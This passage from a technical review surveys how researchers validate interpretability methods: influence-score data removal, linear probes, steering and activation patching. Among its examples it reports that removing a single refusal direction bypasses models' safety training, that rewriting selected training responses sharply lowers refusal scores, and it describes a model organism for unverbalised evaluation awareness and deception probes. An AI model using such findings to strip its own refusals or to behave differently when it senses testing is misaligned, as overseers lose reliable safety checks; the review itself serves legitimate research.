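The weak results on facts are ambiguous. Removing the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, together with many that mentioned only one, lowered accuracy by just 3.7 points in one model and 3.2 in the other, so most of the facts that the models knew survived the filter. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and only 19% mentioned both. The test counts the sentences with only one half as misses, but the model may well have learned from them, and nobody tested this by removing those top-ranked sentences. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

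### Removing the top of the ranking

Dai and colleagues fill this gap in their grammar study by removing the indirect evidence. They trained five models on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and computed influence scores for 15 grammatical patterns using EK-FAC, a common approximation of the inverse Hessian. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences among the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Control runs removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. In total, they trained 270 models for this validation, and the study took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

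Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific, since accuracy on a pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own evidence was removed and 0.3 points when another pattern's evidence was removed. These results strongly support the ranking, because Dai and colleagues retrained from scratch and used different sentence pairs for scoring and testing. However, the results support only the claim that the top group matters more than other groups. As Dai and colleagues point out, they don't show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

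Similar tests on fine-tuned models have often failed. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 documents and looked for the sources of habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents with EK-FAC, probes and a language model acting as a judge, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For most habits, this worked no better than removing documents at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

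A failure like this could mean that the ranking is wrong or that no small group of documents is responsible. Rosser and Lee ran a control that helps distinguish these explanations. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave beyond financial topics, with 6,000 harmless ones, and used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove.

| Documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
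|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Random half | 13.9% |
| Top half by EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| Top half by probe | 2.7% |
| Top half by the judge model | 0.0% |

The judge found nearly all the harmful documents here, so its failure on the other habits is hard to explain by a poor ranking alone. A better explanation is that the model had already acquired those habits before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also increased most of them, but it did not increase refusal. EK-FAC was barely better than chance even when the source was known, so its failures may be due to both a poor ranking and the model's existing habits.

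Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success with data of this narrow kind. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, and removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every case. They also trained models on only the highest-scoring examples. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples produced a score about ten times higher. This second test is useful for data with many redundant examples, where removing a few may change nothing.

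Removing the top examples is also a good way to compare two versions of a method. Yu and colleagues noticed that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently, even when those tokens state the fact in question. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), so it is a hundred times smaller at p = 0.99. They switched to log-odds and retrained without the top-ranked documents from an existing set of facts, averaging over eight random seeds. When they removed the most documents, the switch increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the drop increased from 30% to 46% when they also counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens.

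### Rewriting the selected examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of training examples predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then compared three ways of changing these same examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, and replacing the responses while keeping the instructions.

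Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights worked no better. Rewriting their responses had large effects. The models abstained more after training on responses rewritten to decline to answer, and less after training on responses rewritten to answer anyway. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

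The experiment was repeated for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the model's scores on two safety tests, where higher is safer. The selected examples are those that should most strengthen refusal.

| Change | WJB-Harmful | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Delete selected examples | 0.784 | 0.825 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.806 |
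| Double the weight of selected examples | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Double the weight of random examples | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite selected examples to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Rewrite random examples to encourage refusal | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite selected examples to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples to discourage refusal | 0.346 | 0.631 |

The random controls in this table are needed to separate the effect of selecting examples from the effect of the new text. On WJB-Harmful, discouraging refusal in random examples did almost as much damage as doing so in the selected ones, so nearly all of the damage came from the new text. On HarmBench, using the selected examples instead of random ones roughly doubled the damage.

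None of this confirms the influence scores, because they don't predict the effect of rewriting. Write I(x, y) for the score of an instruction x with response y, and N for the number of training examples. Changing the example's weight from 1 to α should change the behaviour by about

(α − 1) · I(x, y)/N.

Replacing y with a new response ỹ should change it by about

[I(x, ỹ) − I(x, y)]/N.

The ranking contains only I(x, y), the score of the original response. Rewriting a response with a score of zero can still have a large effect if the new response has a large influence. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction and use the scores only to decide where to edit.

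Influence scores estimate the effect of removing or upweighting a training example, so deletion and doubling are the right tests, and the ranking failed both. The success of rewriting supports a different claim, that the scores find instructions where a new response will have an unusually strong effect, though influence functions may not be necessary for that. When Luo and colleagues instead chose the examples whose activations pointed most strongly towards "unanswerable", rewriting them to discourage abstention worked about as well. Rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many of the original responses were already abstentions. Some edits also have no effect. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training documents, the model used bold in just as many answers.

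Dai and colleagues also used EK-FAC and also removed about 2.5% of the data, yet found clear effects. The most likely reason for the difference is that their models learned grammar entirely from the corpus being tested. A fine-tuned model gets much of its behaviour from earlier training, which deleting fine-tuning examples can't undo.

### Matching the test to the claim

Researchers who want to explain an existing model's behavior should reproduce its training run as closely as possible, with the same starting parameters, data order and optimizer. Retraining on random subsets of the data suits this purpose. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the predicted changes are ranked, and a plot of predicted against observed changes shows whether their sizes are also right. If the run is too long to score as a whole, researchers should limit their claim to the part of the run they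 tested.

Testing whether an influence ranking will hold for the next model requires retraining with new random choices, such as starting parameters and data order. To reduce noise, a good design pairs each removal run with a control run that shares these choices. Repeating the pair with different choices shows whether the effect is general. Dai and colleagues did this with five sets of starting parameters but computed a new ranking for each. Anyone who plans to reuse one ranking should compute it once and test it on runs that were not used to produce it.

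Claiming that certain examples are the *source* of a behaviour requires more controls. Besides removing a matched random group, researchers should test removing the top results from a keyword search and those from a probe, since both methods take less computation than influence functions. They should also include a case with a known source and check whether the behaviour appears after training on unrelated data. If it does, removing examples is unlikely to eliminate it, however good the ranking is.

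If the decision is about a few large data sources, it is simpler to skip the scores and delete each source in turn, replacing it with other data that keeps the overall mix the same. If the plan is to edit examples, the test should use that same edit and also apply it to random examples.

The variation between repeats of the unmodified run determines how many runs a test needs. With unpaired runs, an effect as large as the standard deviation needs about eight runs per group to reach twice its standard error. An effect a tenth of that size needs about 800 per group, so removing more data is then a better use of computation than adding repeats.

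## Probes: information a model holds and information it uses

Unlike gradient estimates and influence scores, a probe doesn't predict the effect of a change. A high probe score therefore can't show by itself that a model uses the property the probe detects.

### Training and testing a probe

A *linear probe* can test whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. A researcher runs the model on labelled statements and stores the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. The probe gives each statement the score w·h + b, where h is the list of stored activations and w holds one weight for each. Training adjusts w and the constant b to make true statements score high and false ones low, without changing the language model. The weights w also define a direction in activation space, which later experiments can remove or steer along.

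The probe is tested on statements left out of its training, and near copies have to stay on the same side of that split. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which asks models whether one thing causes another, therefore keeps each question together with its reversed version. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work for every kind of text.

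### Baselines and control tasks

The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Another is the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on a randomised copy of the model, which can be surprisingly high. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe can read almost any smooth target from a large enough collection of random nonlinear features. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds a check for whether an equally simple function can read the property directly from the input. If it can, the network needn't have learned the property. For example, a linear probe can recover a rough map of geography from counts of which words occur together.

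A *control task* tests whether a probe could succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019. They gave each word a random label, so that every "cat" might count as a verb and every "run" as a noun. A probe can only solve this task by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task (invented figures), its selectivity is 5 points, so most of its success could come from memorisation. Belinkov notes that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones, and that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences.

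A probe can pass these controls and still have learned a property that only correlates with the intended one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a test by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes did badly on negated statements. The probes had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in their training data but not in the negated statements.

Even a probe that passes every control doesn't show whether the model uses the property the probe detects. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations.

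### A network that computes a sum and ignores it

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units:

- first unit = i + j
- second unit = i + j + k
- third unit = k

The output is 0 × the first unit + 1 × the second + 0 × the third. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit reads i + j perfectly for every input by copying the unit's value. But changing that value from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9, because the first unit's weight in the output is zero.

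The example also shows why a probe's direction is a poor guide to where to intervene. A probe with access to all three units can read i + j from the first unit or subtract the third from the second (9 − 4 = 5), and both methods are perfectly accurate. Adding 1 along the first probe's direction, (1, 0, 0), leaves the output unchanged, while adding 1 along the second's, (0, 1, −1), raises it to 10. That increase doesn't show that the network uses i + j as a separate quantity, because it came from changing the unit that holds the total.

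### Removing, swapping and steering

Researchers have three common ways to test whether a model uses what a probe reads. *Removal* deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. If v is that direction scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model depends on the direction v for a task, its performance on that task should fall.

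*Swapping* is activation patching, used here to test what a location stores. Suppose we think a different network adds 1, 2 and 3 by first storing 1 + 2 at some location. Geiger and colleagues would run the network on 4, 5 and 6, where the stored sum should be 9, and insert the activations from that location into the run on 1, 2 and 3. The output should then change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. This is a stricter test than checking whether accuracy falls, because many kinds of damage could lower accuracy.

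*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, so h′ = h + αv. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) treats steering and removal as tests of separate causal properties, because steering along a direction may change behaviour even if the model doesn't normally depend on it. Any of these interventions can also be incomplete or do unrelated damage.

An early example of the approach is *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they used a linear probe to find the directions in which a model encoded a property, removed those directions, and measured the change in the model's performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

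An intervention needs controls too. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) studies robot models whose activations reveal that something has rotated the robot, and tests whether the robot's next turn depends on the decoded rotation. It compares the rotation direction with twenty random directions of the same size and with a positive control, the direction that encodes where the target lies. In one model, the rotation direction had an effect of 0.002 and the target direction 0.079, so the test could detect a direction that mattered. In the other two models, the target direction had effects of only 0.007 and 0.001, so a null result for rotation is much less informative there.

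### Two cases of a readable board or map

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which a probe and an intervention agree. Its developers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Their probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7% (Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2024). But a sufficiently powerful probe might have read the list of moves from the activations and computed the board itself. To rule this out, the developers edited the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

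*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported less consistent results in models that handle both images and text. For each model, the researchers calculated a single direction, the difference between its average activations for text and for images. They then used text-only prompts of two kinds. Navigation prompts described a walk and asked whether it ended where it began, while logic prompts asked for the value of a logical expression. The researchers tested whether a one-dimensional probe could tell the two tasks apart using only each prompt's position along the direction. The intervention removed some or all of the direction to test whether this harmed performance on navigation more than on logic.

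| Measurement | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, image-understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on all activations | 100% | At least 99.9% |
| Accuracy of a probe on the one direction | 100% | 73% |
| Extra loss in navigation accuracy after removal | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, not significant |

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer cut navigation accuracy by 27.6 points and raised logic accuracy by 5.6. In BAGEL, the probe did significantly better than probes on random directions, yet removal had no selective effect. Removing 16 directions together did more harm, but logic accuracy fell more than navigation accuracy (32.3 points against 19.7). The information in BAGEL may therefore be mixed with more general processing.

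These probes only had to identify the task, and the two tasks use different words. So Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained more probes on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the walk ended ahead of the start or behind it. The new probes were 83–90% accurate across ten model configurations, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The highest accuracy came from Emu3, which answered only 12–18% of the navigation questions correctly. The researchers conclude that Emu3 must hold information it fails to use. That may be too strong, because in most of the models, including Emu3, the probe worked best at the earliest layer, so it may have picked up cues in the prompt rather than a position the model had worked out.

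### Truth and deception probes

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

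They then removed groups of 16 features. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features near the top of the probe's ranking only and 1% for random features. Removing 54 of the shared features flipped 27%. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. This is good evidence that much of what the probe reads has little effect on the answer.

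The contrast partly results from the selection method, because shared features had to have large gradients to qualify. It also shrank on data not used for the rankings, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The ranking by alignment was also limited because it ignored how active each feature was. A selection that took activity into account, still without using the model's gradients, flipped 17.6%. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way.

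A direction can also be better for reading a property than for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Δμ is the *mean difference*, the average activation for examples with the property minus the average for those without it. Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. When λ is very large, w_λ points along the mean difference. A smaller λ makes the probe give less weight to directions where examples with the same label vary a lot, which usually improves it.

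The best probe may steer badly. Suppose the first activation is y + n and the second is n, where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise. The mean difference between true and false statements is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation removes the noise and leaves y. If later layers use only the first activation, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that activation by 1, while a push of the same length along the probe's direction changes it by only 0.71.

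Sadeghi and Becker tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions at steering strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. In 59 of 60 cases in a wider test across layers, models and both properties, the best steering direction lay at least as far towards the mean difference as the best probe did.

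The mean difference isn't the only possible remedy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes steer much better, and detect nearly as well, when training restricts them to directions with a large effect on later layers. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the mean difference was the least successful of the tested directions across 48 combinations of model and dataset. That study counted statistically significant effects instead of comparing effect sizes at a fixed level of side effects, so the two results may be compatible. Still, no type of probe has proved reliable enough for researchers to skip the intervention.

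*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates a general truth direction from directions that each apply to one type of statement. Steering along most of the specific directions improved truthfulness slightly, by an average of 0.05 on the paper's scale, while steering along the general direction reduced it.

Some null results are weaker evidence than they seem. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered the truth perfectly from a model that gave rivals false answers, but pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on those answers. Without the pushes, the model never gave rivals truthful answers, so the test could only have detected an increase in honesty. The pushes were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical size of the activations.

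The measured outcome can also determine whether steering appears to work. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes that detect hallucinations, or made-up answers. Steering along the probes' directions corrected none of the errors in seven models, at any of six strengths. The directions may still have had a role, because steering cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" and counted how many wrong answers became "I don't know". Among errors that the models rarely repeated when asked again, these abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for random directions. Among errors that the models repeated consistently, they rose by only 2 to 5 points.

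### Refusal and test awareness

Some of the best evidence that models use a direction comes from work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction bypassed models' safety training, and that adding it caused refusals. But the size of the effect varies between models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions to harmless prompts increased refusals sharply in Llama, moderately in Qwen and less in Gemma.

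Models also encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so a probe for one does not test for the other. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, which found harmfulness encoded mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.16). Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a Llama rerun with pushes of matched size and a random-direction control, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies.

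There is less evidence on test awareness, which is whether a model treats a prompt as an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a special marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that it was or wasn't being evaluated had a large effect on how often it produced the marker, and steering its activations had a smaller one. The effect of the prompts shows that the behaviour depends on evaluation cues, so the smaller effect of steering suggests that the chosen directions captured only part of the information the model uses.

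### Used properties that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can fail because it is applied to the wrong tokens. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built test-awareness probes for six models. For one model, the probe was near chance at most layers when applied to the last token, so the researchers also averaged its score over the whole prompt.

A probe can also fail because the researcher looks for the wrong property. Othello-GPT's developers needed a nonlinear probe to read whether a piece was black or white, but Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could read whether it belonged to the player about to move. Suppose one activation is +1 for that player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and another is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Their product gives the piece's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two activations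 classifies all four combinations correctly, although the model has enough information to determine the colour.

Some properties may be represented nonlinearly no matter how they are described. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in layered, "onion" representations. As of August 2025, it reported no known example of a nonlinear representation with a proven causal role in a large pretrained language model. Researchers could look for such cases with more flexible probes, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a very flexible probe can succeed because of its own power rather than what the model represents. Swap tests have a similar problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any algorithm to any network, and its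 swap tests succeeded almost perfectly even in networks with random parameters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their text-image direction in Qwen3-VL-8B distinguished navigation from logic prompts with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing it across the first nine layers cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81% to 53%, though it barely affected navigation in this model. A direction can therefore matter without separating navigation from logic. But the apparent disagreement is between measurements on different tasks, and nobody tested how well the direction encodes the information needed for the coloured-object questions.

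### Probes as detectors

A claim about mechanism, such as "the model refuses because it represents the request as harmful", needs evidence from an intervention. A detector only has to raise an alarm at the right time, so a null ablation doesn't refute it. The first unit in Geiger and colleagues' network would be a perfect detector of i + j, even though removing it has no effect on the output. Successful steering doesn't validate a detector either. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the mean difference steered truthfulness better than the best probe did, but its AUROC across the two properties was only 0.60 to 0.89.

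The more demanding test for a detector is how well it performs on new kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on relatively short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that combined a request with large amounts of code, often more than 900,000 tokens in total.

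| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

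The plain average fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute the attack's score. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score +9 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is (900 − 400)/500 = 1, so the probe detects the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it. Taking the highest score avoids dilution, but a long harmless prompt is then much more likely to contain a token that sets off a false alarm. Using windows of ten tokens was a compromise that kept both error rates low, at 3.0% and 1.2%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

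Truth probes need the same kind of test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and short question-answering tasks. This supports using them as detectors on such inputs, but the study did not test whether the models used the information the probes read.

A detector also has to work at a particular threshold and with realistic numbers of harmful prompts. Suppose one long prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million such prompts, the ten-token version would catch 97 of the 100 attacks but raise about 12,300 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also tried having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recheck only the uncertain prompts. Rechecking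 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large.

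## When patching, ablation or steering is the method at fault

Experiments on activations can also be wrong, although the comparisons so far have mostly treated them as correct when judging gradient estimates and probes. Retraining can mislead because runs vary at random, and red-teaming can mislead because graders make mistakes. An intervention on activations usually gives the same number every time, so its result can look exact even when it is misleading.

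### Components that cover for one another

A network might have two heads, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Each head outputs 1 when active, and the score is y = min(1, A + B), which behaves like a logical OR.

| A | B | Score | Change from the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither head matters. Attribution patching also returns zero for both, because the score is flat around A + B = 2. A component may therefore be important even if its gradient estimate and single ablation both show no effect, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

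In *self-repair*, a later component changes what it does after an earlier one is removed. Researchers first described this in GPT-2, where "backup heads" took over from ablated ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated the direct effect from a normal run, and measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output and letting the later layers recompute.

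For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. It might be expected to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late neuron layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it by less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that normally adds 10 would appear to add only 3. One proposed cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

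The ablation correctly shows how much the output would fall if the layer were gone. It is misleading only as a measure of what the layer contributes in an undisturbed run. To detect self-repair, researchers can recalculate the direct effects of all later components after the ablation. Any component whose direct effect has grown is a candidate for ablating together with the layer. This leaves far fewer pairs to test than an exhaustive search, since even GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs.

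### States the model never reaches

An ablation replaces an activation with another value, and the result can depend on which value is used. Suppose an activation a is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and the later layers add |a − 10| to the score. The activation contributes 1 on every prompt.

| Replacement | New activation | New contribution | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
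| Zero | 0 | 10 | +9 |
| Mean over prompts | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Value from another prompt (resampling) | 9 or 11 | 1 | 0 |

No prompt produces an activation of 0 or 10, so the first two results describe states that the model never reaches. Resampling correctly shows that switching between the activation's two usual values makes no difference. But it can't detect a constant contribution. If the activation were 12 on every prompt, it would always add 2, and swapping one 12 for another would change nothing. Resampling also has to be repeated, because individual replacements can vary a lot. McGrath and colleagues found this with replacements from 15 other prompts, which together removed nearly all of a layer's direct effect.

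Even natural values can combine into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a disc of natural activations, of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution. Such mixtures can exaggerate an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports a sentiment task in Pythia-410M where patching the states at two words changed the answer about 1.2 times as much as switching the entire input.

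The choice of the second prompt matters too, because a patch does nothing if the component has the same activation on both prompts. If the prompts contain the same two names in a different order, patching a head that records only which names occur will have no effect, however much the model relies on that head. A second prompt with new names could reveal its effect.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and *pernicious* if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. The intervention can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

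### Switching on a dormant route

Many experiments patch a single direction instead of a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals x. The first value varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, because it is always 0. Only the third value carries x to the output.

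Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching the first value gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second changes nothing. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 4 + 1 = 5, the same output that patching the real signal would give. This happens because the two runs differ in the disconnected first value, and patching along this direction turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant second value, which is otherwise zero.

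Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 on the drink-giving type of task. They wanted to change the model's information about which name came first, so they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired answer. They trained one direction in the neurons of layer 8, where earlier work had found no significant contribution, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

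| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream has no strictly disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues used the part that three important later heads don't read. Removing that part made little difference to the effect in the residual stream. In layer 8, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which contain no learned information about names.

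Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along directions that the next step ignores, so a sound direction may have a disconnected part too. In the tiny network, the third value's direction carries the real signal, yet removing its disconnected part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the check wrongly rejects a sound direction.

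The figure of 1.8 depends on the scale used. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without rescaling it to length 1. On the same scale, the misleading direction gives 2.6. With rescaling, both directions give 5. The check can't separate them on either scale because only one direction affects the output of a single-output network. In GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs, the check did separate the two learned directions.

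The dispute is also about how to score the patch. The layer 8 patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 also halves the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. At their average logit difference of 3.5, the right name is 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and a 46.7% cut would leave it about 6 times as likely. Counting changed answers misses a shift of that size, and a percentage can make a tiny shift look large, so it is better to report both, along with the logit difference itself.

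Wu and colleagues have a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. That experiment trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction could have overfitted. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), now including Geiger from the other side of the dispute, write in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The remaining disagreement is partly over whether to call a dormant route an illusion or a discovery about the network. For a claim about how GPT-2 normally tracks name order, the −8% from patching the whole layer is more relevant than the 46.7% from a trained direction.

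*Whose Effect Is It?* applies this comparison with the whole state much more widely. At one word in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state had 9% of the effect on the answer that switching the entire input had, while patching a direction learned by DAS had 86%. Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training DAS to match the whole state's effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess. A learned direction is therefore suspect if it has a larger effect than the whole state it belongs to.

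Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones is a less useful check. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. On a pronoun task, two measures of distance from natural activations identified those patches with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because patches that used a hidden route tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful patches did.

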